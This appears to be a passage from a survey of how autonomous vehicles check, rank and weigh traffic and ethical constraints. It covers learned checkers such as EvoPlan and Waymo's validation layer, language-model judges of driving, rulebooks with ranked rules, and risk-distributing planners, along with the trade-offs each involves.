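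Another approach is to infer what is forbidden from what good drivers avoid. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, assume that an expert gets as much reward as possible, for example by arriving quickly, without violating an unknown constraint *c* ≤ 0. If *r* is the reward, then leaving aside the physics of the vehicle, the expert's choice has to satisfy

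∇*r* = λ∇*c*, with λ ≥ 0 and λ*c* = 0

Here ∇ stands for the direction and rate of steepest increase. Either no small change would raise the reward (λ = 0), or the expert has reached the edge of what is allowed (*c* = 0) and could gain more only by crossing it. The method therefore generates trajectories close to the expert's that would have earned a higher reward, and trains a network to treat them as forbidden. If an expert in a hurry holds 50 km/h on an empty road, the network learns to treat 55 as forbidden. The method worked better than earlier ones on simulated robots, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. For example, if a driver slowed to 40 to look for a house number, the checker would learn that 45 is forbidden.

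*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (2024) instead uses the trajectories a planner produces during training. It treats them as an unlabelled mix of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and alternates between estimating the constraint from them and retraining the planner to obey it.

### EvoPlan's spoiled drives

*EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) creates bad examples of driving by altering good ones. A program takes a recorded drive and pushes one or two measurements out of their usual range. It might raise the speed, shorten the gap to the car in front or take the car through a red light. The researchers wrote ten such changes, and a language model adds one more to each clip. Each change specifies only which direction is worse, for example that a smaller gap is worse than a larger one, and not the point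 at which the gap becomes too small.

A search then looks for a formula in signal temporal logic that separates the good drives from the spoiled ones. A language model proposes formulas and edits the more successful ones over many rounds. Each formula Φ receives a score:

score(Φ) = average of ρ over good drives − λ<sub>1</sub> × average of max(0, ρ) over spoiled drives − λ<sub>2</sub> × complexity of Φ

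As before, ρ is robustness. The formula gains points when good drives satisfy it by a wide margin and loses points when spoiled drives satisfy it at all. Suppose the formula is a single speed cap, three good drives reach 12, 13 and 14 m/s, three spoiled ones reach 18, 20 and 22, and λ<sub>1</sub> is 4. Leaving out complexity, a cap of 14 scores 1, a cap of 18 scores 5, and a cap of 25 scores −8 because it accepts every spoiled drive. The best cap is 18, the speed of the slowest spoiled drive. In the researchers' tests, the size of the changes hardly affected the thresholds, although this example suggests it would determine them. Varying that size by a factor of 16 moved the thresholds by a median of 0.6%.

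The conditions come from data, but people can read the formula as they would a hand-written rule. The search used nuPlan, a collection of recorded driving in four cities, and produced a rule about stopping at red lights, minimum values for distance and time to collision, and speed caps that depend on the lane.

Nukapotula and colleagues used this formula to supervise a vision-language model driving in Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test. About once a second, the model receives an image from the front camera and chooses to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. The checker predicts where each option would take the car over the next few steps. It vetoes the model's choice if its predicted path violates the formula and a vehicle or pedestrian is close. As described, that second condition would let the car run a red light at an empty junction. After a veto, the car takes the option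 with the highest robustness, even if all four violate the formula. A setting called α gives some weight to the model's preference.

| Setting | Driving score | Collisions | Red lights run | Total infractions | Vetoes | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 62.96 | 14 | 13 | 20 | 0 | 32 |
| α = 0 (strict) | 65.61 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7,784 | 30 |
| α = 0.20 | 65.07 | 9 | 5 | 12 | 7,041 | 31 |
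| α = 0.30 | 66.20 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8,552 | 31 |
| α = 0.50 | 64.85 | 9 | 7 | 13 | 10,157 | 31 |

The strict checker cut collisions from 14 to 4 and total infractions from 20 to 7. (In most rows, collisions and red-light violations add up to more than the total, so the total must count some events differently.) The driving score, which combines progress with penalties for infractions, rose only slightly, partly because the car covered a little less of its routes. Collisions varied between 4 and 9 with no clear pattern as α changed, so small differences between settings may be chance. Every setting had fewer collisions than driving without a checker.

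The researchers do not report how many of the vetoes were false. The checker overruled the model 7,784 times, or for about two hours of simulated driving at one decision a second, and reduced collisions by ten. Many of the vetoes probably came in long runs, each during a single incident.

To find out what the spoiled drives contribute, Nukapotula and colleagues fitted several checkers to SCAND, a collection of recordings of people steering robots along pavements. They also tested each checker on a separate simulator in which robots move among people.

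| Checker fitted from | Recorded drives accepted | Weakest kind of spoiled drive rejected | Contacts with people detected | Contact-free periods accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of recorded values | 0% | not reported | 100% | 42.8% |
| TeLEx, an earlier method using good examples only | 93.2% | 2.6% | 49.9% | 78.8% |
| EvoPlan with spoiled drives | 78.3% | 45.7% | 51.8% | 77.7% |
| EvoPlan without spoiled drives | 98.3% | 0% | 47.7% | 79.0% |

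Without the spoiled drives, detection of the hardest kind of violation fell from 45.7% to zero. Detection of contacts with people, which the researchers had not manufactured, changed by only about four percentage points. Even the full method missed almost half of these contacts, and it rejected more than a fifth of the recorded drives it was supposed to accept. It was more useful as a veto than these figures suggest, perhaps because a checker that runs at every step has several chances to catch the same mistake. It cut the share of runs that ended in a collision from 38.1% to 18.5% for one navigation program and from 30.1% to 5.2% for another, with little effect on how often either reached its goal.

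The researchers also withheld all the changes of one type at a time and measured how much of the improvement remained. Only 4% remained when they withheld changes to crowd density, and 10% when they withheld changes to speed and other properties of motion. This weakens the case for learning as a way to avoid listing conditions. Developers no longer have to write down thresholds, but they still have to choose the measurements and think of the ways a drive could go wrong. If nobody thinks of blocking an ambulance, the search is unlikely to produce a formula against it. Nukapotula and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover only the norms that their changes and measurements can represent.

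They also distinguish codified rules, such as stopping at a red light, from the preferences of a population. The pavement recordings produced 17 conditions of the second type. One requires the robot to keep at least 0.6 metres from others unless three or more people are nearby. No code states this norm, and it is the sort people hope to find in data. But the same procedure produces both types, and a formula doesn't show which type it is. A speed cap learned from nuPlan may look like a legal rule even though it describes what drivers did, and a veto would enforce it as strictly as a law.

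### Waymo's validation layer and Critic

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) says that an AI-based layer in the company's robotaxis checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer's methods include reinforcement learning, which trains software through rewards and penalties, and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the whole industry would also favour Waymo over newer competitors.

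Waymo has a second learned judge, called the Critic, which reviews driving afterwards and cannot veto anything. It searches records of real and simulated trips for bad driving, from breaking traffic law to braking uncomfortably. According to Waymo's December 2025 account, the company then generates a better alternative to each flagged event, trains the planner on it and tests the new planner in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone. This gives Waymo examples of bad driving paired with improved versions, which most driving records lack. Waymo's cars have also now driven far more miles without a human driver than with one, so the source of the records has changed. Waymo doesn't say whether the onboard checker learns from these examples.

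Waymo's planner (called the Driver), Simulator and Critic all come from one large network, the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo adapts it to each task, then trains smaller networks to imitate the adapted versions, because the large ones are too slow to run in a car or over millions of miles of records. The part of the model that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so the planner and the checker may share some errors.

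Waymo has not disclosed which laws the onboard checker covers, how it represents them or what the car does after a veto. It also has not published how often the checker vetoes a trajectory, how many of those vetoes are false or how many violations it misses.

The public record shows that some violations get through. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the American road safety regulator is investigating 2,895 Waymo vehicles because they continued to pass school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo said it had finished installing a software fix by mid-November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that. In Austin, where the school district recorded 19 violations, one car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to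 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that on 17 November 2026, after encounters with construction zones, California ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways.

Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these cases, because Waymo has not published how often its planner proposes such manoeuvres or whether the checker tests for them. But the checker repeatedly did not stop cars from breaking the rule about school buses. An onboard system that checks trajectories against traffic laws should be able to enforce that rule, because it is explicit and easy to write down.

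### Language models as judges of driving

A language model has learned from many texts about law and driving, so it might be able to judge a trajectory without thousands of labelled violations. Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system in which one module finds the applicable traffic laws and a language model interprets them for the planner, separating binding law from advice. Recent tests suggest that small or general-purpose models do this badly on their own, and much better when other software finds the law or measures the distances.

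Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, asked Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, what Chinese traffic law requires in 896 combinations of road conditions. They compared its answers with answers people had derived from the statutes, using F1, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. The model alone scored 0.234 on what a driver must do and 0.152 on what a driver must not do. It did well on driving licence exam questions, so it could reproduce the rules in textbook form but could not identify which ones applied on a given road.

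The researchers then sorted 310 legal provisions by the situations they cover, using a list of 227 features such as "T-intersection". The system retrieves a provision only if the scene has all the features it requires, and the language model then turns the provision's text into instructions. This raised the scores to 0.733 and 0.772. These are big improvements, but a checker with these scores would still make many mistakes. F1 also measures wording, so it only approximates whether an answer is legally correct.

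Jian and colleagues also installed a compliance monitor in 20 automated vehicles at a Chinese competition. The vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic, in 15 situations designed to provoke violations. More than half failed to give way properly, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. The monitor recorded violations without preventing them, so the test does not show how it would perform if it could veto a vehicle's actions.

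In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise unreasonable driving. They selected recordings in which human drivers scored badly on fixed rules and asked people whether the driving was still reasonable in context. People labelled 23.3% of the 1,083 two-second clips in the test set as failures. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that a judge scores a random reasonable clip higher than a random failure, so guessing gives 50%.

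| Judge | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% |
| Fixed rules | 57.7% |
| Network trained directly on the human labels | 58.4% |
| DriveJudge | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on up to 76.7% of clips, no better than a judge that accepted everything. The clips were deliberately difficult, and newer models have since replaced both of the general-purpose models tested, so the figures are weak evidence about routine driving or the best current models.

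DriveJudge uses a vision-language model to select which of seven rules are relevant to a scene, and ordinary code to calculate how well the trajectory satisfies each rule. Suppose a car moves out of its lane to pass an obstacle and scores 1 for avoiding collisions, 0.9 for progress and 0 for lane keeping. With equal weights its average is 0.63, but if the model marks lane keeping as irrelevant, the average rises to 0.95. This is one way to handle exceptions that nobody has listed. DriveJudge's judgments still differed from the human labels on about 16% of clips at its best setting, and an error about relevance could remove a rule that should have applied.

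Song and colleagues tested a similar judge on pairs of trajectories, and it agreed with the human annotator 76% of the time. One trajectory in each pair came from a human driver, and the annotator preferred that one 78% of the time. A model that had only learned to recognise human driving could therefore match the judge's score without using the context.

*Generalist Meets Specialists* (2026) also reports a benefit from specialised tools. On 1,999 yes-or-no questions from a city's traffic police, about offences such as running red lights and crossing solid lines, its system's reported accuracy was 15.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best general model. That work involves reviewing evidence after an offence, when there is more time than during driving. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space to work alone. However, some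 of the legal work can be done in advance. Jian and colleagues attached legal requirements to maps of more than 1,500 kilometres of road so that a car could look them up while driving.

### What drivers do and what the law requires

The main objection to learning from human driving is that people break the law. According to the British government's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on free-flowing 30 mph roads in 2024, as did 44% on motorways. Any speed cap that accepts more than 57% of the drivers on those 30 mph roads must be above 30 mph. Altering the recordings to create examples of bad driving does not solve this problem. EvoPlan treats every recorded drive as acceptable and creates its speeding examples by going beyond the range of recorded speeds, so it classes common illegal speeds as acceptable.

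Developers' data sets have the same flaw. Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, studied a large set of Waymo traffic recordings from six American cities. After excluding cars travelling well below the speed limit, they found that drivers strictly obeyed it a little over 60% of the time, though they rarely exceeded it by more than a third. Kurenkov and colleagues measured the sideways distance between cars and nearby bicycles. In three of their four data sets, including nuPlan, at least a quarter of the distances were below the 1.5 metres that German law requires for overtaking in towns. Not all of these cars were overtaking, but a checker that learned its minimum distance from such data could easily accept the 80-centimetre pass that a legal checker should veto.

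*TrafficSignBench* (2026) tests in simulation whether planners obey road signs. It was created in response to evidence that planners trained on driving data still break basic traffic rules despite scoring well on other benchmarks. Jian and colleagues blame such failures mainly on most models learning the law only indirectly, through examples. A checker that learns from the same kind of examples will tend to approve the same violations.

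One response is to filter the data. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend this for some collections, to remove both bad driving and measurement errors, which in one case made cars appear to move at almost 100 metres per second. The need varies. In nuPlan's training data, 1.3% of road users exceeded 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), compared with 6.3% in Argoverse 2. But that test uses the same threshold on every street, so it would miss a car driving at 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. A better filter would need the speed limit for each road, and developers who have those limits can put them directly into a rule-based checker. Filtering is more useful for removing clear violations so that a checker can learn something else from the remaining drives, such as how much to slow down in rain.

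Bogdoll and colleagues offer a different defence. They argue that people often bend rules slightly to keep traffic moving, and that a car that never does so can disrupt the flow. This is a reason to want some flexibility in a planner or a checker, but it does not make a learned checker a valid test of legality, because breaking a traffic law is illegal even when many drivers do it.

A more promising reply is to learn from people's judgments of driving instead of from the driving itself. Sun, Xie and colleagues' annotators labelled 15.3% of the selected clips of human driving as failures, and these labels supply the examples of bad driving that ordinary records lack. But the annotators judged whether the driving was reasonable, not whether it was lawful. DriveJudge's training also treats a rule as irrelevant whenever a driver scored badly on it and the annotator approved of the driving. If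 annotators think it reasonable to keep up with speeding traffic, a judge trained this way would learn to ignore the speed limit in such cases.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by taking clear legal limits from signs, maps and statutes, and learning only what the law leaves open. That works for speed limits and the distance to a cyclist, but less well for a "sufficient" following distance, where developers may have to take the number from human driving. Bogdoll and colleagues checked drivers against the American advice to stay three seconds behind the car in front. Just over half complied, counting drivers with no car ahead. A checker that enforced the advice would reject the normal driving of almost half the drivers in the study, while one fitted to their driving would accept gaps that safety guidance warns against.

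## Ranking and weighing constraints instead of vetoing

A veto helps only if the car has an acceptable alternative, whether people write the checker's conditions or fit them to data. Sometimes there is no such alternative. A car that comes round a bend and finds a fallen load in its lane may have to either hit the load or cross a solid line. If the checker treats the rules against both as hard constraints, it rejects both trajectories. The car may be going too fast to stop, and even if it can stop, it may break another rule by blocking the road.

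In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) give three reasons why a car may find no trajectory that satisfies every rule: other road users may be breaking the rules, the rules as encoded may be too strict, or the software may rely on a false assumption. Halder and colleagues call writing an exception for each conflict in advance cumbersome and often intractable. The number of pairs of rules that might conflict rises from 105 with 15 rules to 19,900 with 200.

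Critics of the veto would therefore have the car compare trajectories and take the least bad one, by ranking the rules in order of importance or by assigning each violation a penalty and adding up the penalties.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe the ranking method that their company, nuTonomy, used on its self-driving cars. The method does not treat any outcome as infeasible, because a car still has to choose an option when all of them are terrible.

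Censi and colleagues start with a set of possible outcomes, each of which includes the movements of the car and everyone around it. A rule is a function *r* that gives each outcome a score, from zero for full compliance to higher numbers for worse violations. The rule's writer therefore has to decide what makes one violation worse than another. A rule for a 45 km/h limit could score 1 for any speeding, but then a car that briefly had to exceed the limit would gain nothing by slowing down again. They suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. Under the second method, ten seconds at up to 50 km/h scores 50, and two seconds at up to 60 km/h scores 30. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will at least brake.

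A rulebook is a finite set of these rules with priorities. The priorities form a partial order in which ties are also possible, which mathematicians call a preorder. One rule can rank above another, two rules can tie, and two rules can have no ranking relative to each other. The priorities then determine an order on outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if:

for every rule *r* with *r*(*x*) > *r*(*y*), there is a higher-ranking rule *r*′ with *r*′(*x*) < *r*′(*y*)

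In other words, *x* may do worse than *y* on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the rules form a single ranked list, the outcomes are in lexicographic order, like words in a dictionary. They are compared on the top rule first, and on the next one only if they tie.

### The double line, with and without an oncoming car

In one example from Censi and colleagues, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle in its lane. It can stay in the lane and hit the obstacle (trajectory *a*), or cross a double solid line into an empty lane (trajectory *b*). The rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line.

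| Trajectory | Collision | Crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: stay in lane | 1 | 0 |
| *b*: cross the line | 0 | 1 |

Trajectory *b* does worse than *a* on the line-crossing rule but better on the collision rule, which ranks higher, so *b* is at least as good as *a*. The reverse is not true, because *a* does worse on collisions and no rule ranks above that one. The car therefore crosses the line, which still breaks a rule, and the rulebook's ranking is the reason it does so.

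Now suppose an oncoming car is in the other lane, so that both trajectories end in a collision. A single collision rule would favour the less severe crash. Censi and colleagues instead split the rule in two, and rank the rule against collisions that would be the autonomous car's fault above the rule against collisions caused by someone else. Trajectory *b* violates the higher rule, because the car would cross into the path of someone driving correctly. Trajectory *a* violates only the lower rule, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. Censi and colleagues say this captures the idea of responsibility in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model behind the following-distance formula.

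They tested both versions on nuTonomy's planner by giving it false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead and crept towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 metres to stop. With a single collision rule, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. With separate rules for fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way.

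The second result is easy to defend when the two crashes are about equally bad. But strict priority would also make the car accept a 15 m/s crash that it did not cause in order to avoid causing one at 1 m/s. That protects the manufacturer from liability but might injure more people. Someone could reply that the car has no right to move a danger onto a driver who has done nothing wrong. This is a moral disagreement, and the rulebook settles it by placing one rule above another. Censi and colleagues think that engineers should not make such choices, and that national or global regulations should set priorities concerning safety and liability after public debate.

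### Refining a rulebook

Because a rulebook can leave some priorities open, a regulator could set the important ones and let manufacturers decide the rest. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has four possible trajectories when it meets a stationary obstacle.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Too close to obstacle | Leaves lane | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: stop behind the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | shortest |
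| *b*: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | second shortest |
| *c*: move out and pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | second longest |
| *d*: move out further | 0 | 0 | 1 | longest |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and the rule about length ranks lowest. The rules on clearance and lane keeping lie between them and are not ranked against each other. This ordering puts *b*, *c* and *d* ahead of *a*, and *c* ahead of *d*, but does not determine whether *b* is better than *c*.

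Developers can complete such a rulebook with three operations. Priority refinement adds a ranking between two rules. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the car squeezes past on *b*, and if clearance ranks higher, it moves out on *c*. Rule aggregation merges two tied rules, for example by taking a weighted sum of their scores. The merged score must rise whenever either original score rises. Rule augmentation adds a new rule below all the others.

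Censi and colleagues prove that none of these operations reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. A country could therefore publish a base rulebook, and a city or manufacturer could add to it without reversing those preferences. However, the guarantee covers new rules only when they are added at the bottom. A new law may need a high rank, as with the 2022 British rule about giving way to pedestrians waiting to cross, and adding it near the top can overturn preferences that engineers had already tested.

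At the time, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including "do not scare farm animals", sorted into about a dozen ranked groups. The groups make the method manageable because ranking them settles the order of most of the 19,900 pairs of rules.

Leaving priorities between rules open can also leave a car with several best trajectories and no way to choose between them. Manas and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by placing every rule in a fully ranked class. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, sorts rules into six groups, from safety-critical rules to passenger comfort, and lets the order of the groups change with the driving context. Changing the order is closer to how people drive, but the car then needs a reliable way to tell which context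 it is in.

### When a tiny difference decides

Strict priority lets a tiny difference on a higher rule override a large difference on a lower one. Halder and colleagues compare a trajectory that scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next with one that scores 3.006 and 2, where lower scores are better. The first wins by 0.001 on the top rule, even though that difference could easily be smaller than the error in the car's sensors.

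They solve this by sorting each score into bands. Speeding by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h could fall in the same band, and speeding by 10 km/h in a higher one. If 3.005 and 3.006 share a band, the trajectories tie on the top rule, and the second trajectory wins on the second rule.

Bands also make the ranking easier to compute. In one example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle under three rules. Avoiding collisions ranks first and has bands 0 and 1, making progress ranks second with bands 0 to 6, and staying in lane ranks third with bands 0 to 3. The planner minimises a single number:

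32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

A trajectory that leaves the lane briefly and returns has bands 0, 1 and 1, for a total of 5. One that keeps to its lane but makes little progress has bands 0, 5 and 0, for a total of 20. One that hits the vehicle has bands 1, 4 and 0, for a total of 48. The worst possible results on the two lower rules total 27, less than the 32 for a collision, so no amount of progress or lane keeping can make up for a collision. Ranking is then equivalent to weighing with the weights spaced far enough apart. Conversely, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) treats an ordinary weighted sum as a rulebook in which all the rules have equal rank.

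Bands reduce the problem without removing it, because two nearly identical trajectories can still fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Halder and colleagues found in 10,000 simple simulated problems that more and narrower bands bring the result closer to strict ranking, but also bring back the sensitivity to small differences. Someone has to decide how large a difference ought to matter. Many people would accept the trade in one of their tests, where the banded method violated the second of eight rules more than strict ranking did, which allowed it to satisfy the third rule completely when strict ranking could not.

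### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, came to the same problem from control engineering. A standard controller chooses the steering that minimises a cost, such as

*J* = *C*<sub>1</sub> Σ *e*(*i*)² + *C*<sub>2</sub> Σ |δ(*j*+1) − δ(*j*)|

Here *e* is the car's distance from its intended path at each moment, δ is the steering angle, and the weights *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> set how much accuracy matters compared with smoothness. Engineers can also add constraints, which limit the paths the controller may consider. Gerdes and Thornton compare costs to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its results, and constraints to deontology, the view that people have duties they must keep even when breaking them would produce a better result. They propose using both costs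 and constraints.

Gerdes and Thornton doubt that weighted penalties alone would work. If the penalty for a collision is a million times larger than the penalty for a sharp turn of the wheel, the calculation can become unstable and produce extreme steering. Penalties can also have perverse moral effects. In an example they take from Noah Goodall, a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists hits the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so puts riders at greater risk for wearing helmets. A car's sensors may also be unable to detect helmets. Gerdes and Thornton therefore prefer duties that depend only on the type of object. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle unless that is necessary to keep the first duty, or any other object unless that is necessary to keep the first two.

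To handle conflicts between duties, they use a slack variable. A constraint *g* ≤ 0 becomes *g* ≤ *s*, where *s* is zero or more, and the controller adds a penalty of *M* × *s* to the objective it minimizes. If *M* is very large, the constraint is hard whenever some trajectory can satisfy it, and otherwise becomes a soft constraint that the car violates as little as possible. More important duties get a larger *M*.

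Their proposal treats traffic laws mostly as costs. They argue that drivers already do this when they roll through stop signs or cross a double line to get around a double-parked car. In their simulations, a car with hard lane boundaries stopped behind an obstacle and stayed there, creating a larger obstacle for everyone else. With soft boundaries, it used the other lane or the shoulder to go around, while the constraint against collisions kept it clear of oncoming traffic.

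The simulations are good evidence for flexibility about lane markings. The argument from habit is weaker, for the same reason that human driving records are a poor guide to legality. Even Gerdes and Thornton find the idea of a car programmed to bend the law "somewhat unsettling".

### Law as the hard constraint, ethics as the soft one

*Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance* (Hayashi, Mitsikas et al., 2023) takes the opposite approach, treating legal norms as hard constraints and ethical norms as soft ones. The planner sends plans to a legal checker one at a time, starting with the lowest-cost plan, until it has a set number of legal plans or runs out of plans to send. The legal checker accepts a plan only if every action in it is legal. An ethical checker then ranks the legal plans, and the planner carries out the highest-ranked one. If circumstances change partway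 through, the planner makes new plans and repeats both checks. The checkers are separate because lawyers and ethicists would each need to maintain their own.

The group's worked example is about data protection, not driving. A company has 16 ways to move a user's personal data between servers and produce job recommendations. The legal checker removes the eight plans that use data without the user's consent. The remaining eight are ranked separately on six ethical norms, including privacy, security and fairness. The ethical checker compares each pair of plans and gives one point to the plan that ranks higher on more norms, or half a point to each if they tie. The winning plan came last on efficiency but first or joint first on the other five norms.

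The two checkers have clearly separate jobs, and the legal one gives a yes or no. This design could work well for a car behind a cyclist. The legal checker would remove any overtake that left less than 1.5 metres, and the ethical checker would choose between waiting and the wider overtakes. The design works badly when the car can avoid a crash only by crossing the double line. If the legal checker has no exception for emergencies, it removes that trajectory before the ethical checker can evaluate it. Hayashi and colleagues do not specify what the planner should do if no plan is legal.

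### Planning by risk

Most moral choices on the road concern small risks, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, rather than crashes that are certain to happen. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that estimates and distributes these risks. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023.

The planner generates many trajectories and calculates a risk for each road user on each one. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

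Δ*v*<sub>A</sub> = *m*<sub>B</sub> / (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>) × √(*v*<sub>A</sub>² + *v*<sub>B</sub>² − 2*v*<sub>A</sub>*v*<sub>B</sub> cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The square root is their speed relative to each other. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 m/s and the car's by 0.6. A curve fitted to American crash records turns this change into a harm between 0 and 1, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The model deliberately leaves out age and gender.

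The planner first applies a maximum acceptable risk. It will not overtake a cyclist if that would exceed the maximum and waiting behind would not. If no trajectory meets the limit, the planner ignores speed and comfort and minimises the risk cost alone. Otherwise, it adds the risk cost to the costs of delay and discomfort. The risk cost is

*J*<sub>risk</sub> = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

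- *J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk across all road users.
- *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- *J*<sub>M</sub> is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- *J*<sub>R</sub> is a discount for risks to people who are partly responsible for them, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

The planner needs more than one principle because minimizing a weighted sum of risks can rule out an even split. Suppose three trajectories put a passenger and a cyclist at risks of 0 and 10, 6 and 6, or 10 and 0, in some small unit. Whatever weights the two people get, one of the extremes has a lower weighted sum than the even split. Adding the equality term lets the planner choose the even split.

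But the result then depends on the weights. Suppose one trajectory gives the passenger a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 5, while another gives each of them 3.5. The first has the lower average (3 against 3.5), and the second has the smaller difference (0 against 4). If the other terms are equal, the planner picks the second trajectory only when the equality weight is more than one-eighth of the weight on the average. With a weight of 1 on the average, changing the equality weight from 0.13 to 0.12 would make the planner give the cyclist five times the passenger's risk, and few people reading the code would notice. If the equality weight is twice the weight on the average, the planner will even choose risks of 5 and 5 over risks of 1 and 3, which would be safer for both people.

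Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle because the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car, and they gave the remaining principles equal weight. Greatest harm can still dominate under equal weights, because it is not multiplied by a small probability and can be hundreds of times larger than average risk unless γ shrinks it. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

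Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the car's risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while the risk to pedestrians and cyclists was much lower. The researchers say that the simulated accidents essentially confirmed this pattern, except that total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. They attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The lower risks mainly show that the planner minimised what it was designed to minimise. In February 2023, the researchers' university in Munich said that they had validated the software only in simulation and planned to test it on the road with a research vehicle (TUM, 2023).

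*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) trains a planner by trial and error, with penalties based on equality and greatest harm. The method treats all road users alike, though extra weights could favour pedestrians and cyclists.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger's planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may know that it has enough room, but the other driver doesn't and might swerve. The researchers' planner also estimates how well others can predict the car's movements. They ran 683 simulated scenarios in which it minimised the car's own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. Minimising the average instead of only the car's own risk lowered the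 risk to each other road user by 8% to 22% and raised the car's own by 7% to 9%. Minimising only the risk to others gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in much more danger. The researchers set other road users' uncertainty about the car by hand, and those users again did not react to it, so the percentages are weak evidence about real traffic.

### What an auditor can check

After a veto, an inspector can look up which condition the trajectory failed. A car that ranks or weighs constraints can break a rule and still have behaved correctly, so the inspector also has to know what else the car could have done. The planner's log may not show this, because a planner that never considered the best trajectory will appear to have chosen well. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which samples a limited number of trajectories, cannot guarantee finding the best one.

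They would therefore add a check after the ranking. In their design, the car looks for the least bad trajectory only when it cannot find or repair one that satisfies every rule. A human operator or an automated system must then approve that trajectory. Otherwise, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This restores a yes-or-no decision, but the approver has to judge whether breaking a rule is justified, which is harder than judging whether the car breaks it. An automated approver could at least generate its own alternatives and test whether any ranked higher.

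Publishing the priorities would help too. Gerdes and Thornton argue that costs and constraints let programmers, regulators and road users discuss openly what a car should prioritize. This works better for rankings than for weights, because most people can discuss whether avoiding a collision should come before staying in lane, but few have an opinion on whether a weight should be 0.12 or 0.13. Halder and colleagues add that suitable weights vary between scenarios and are easy to misinterpret. Instead of the weights themselves, regulators could publish how a car using them behaves in some typical cases, such as how much it will delay a trip to give a cyclist another half metre of space.

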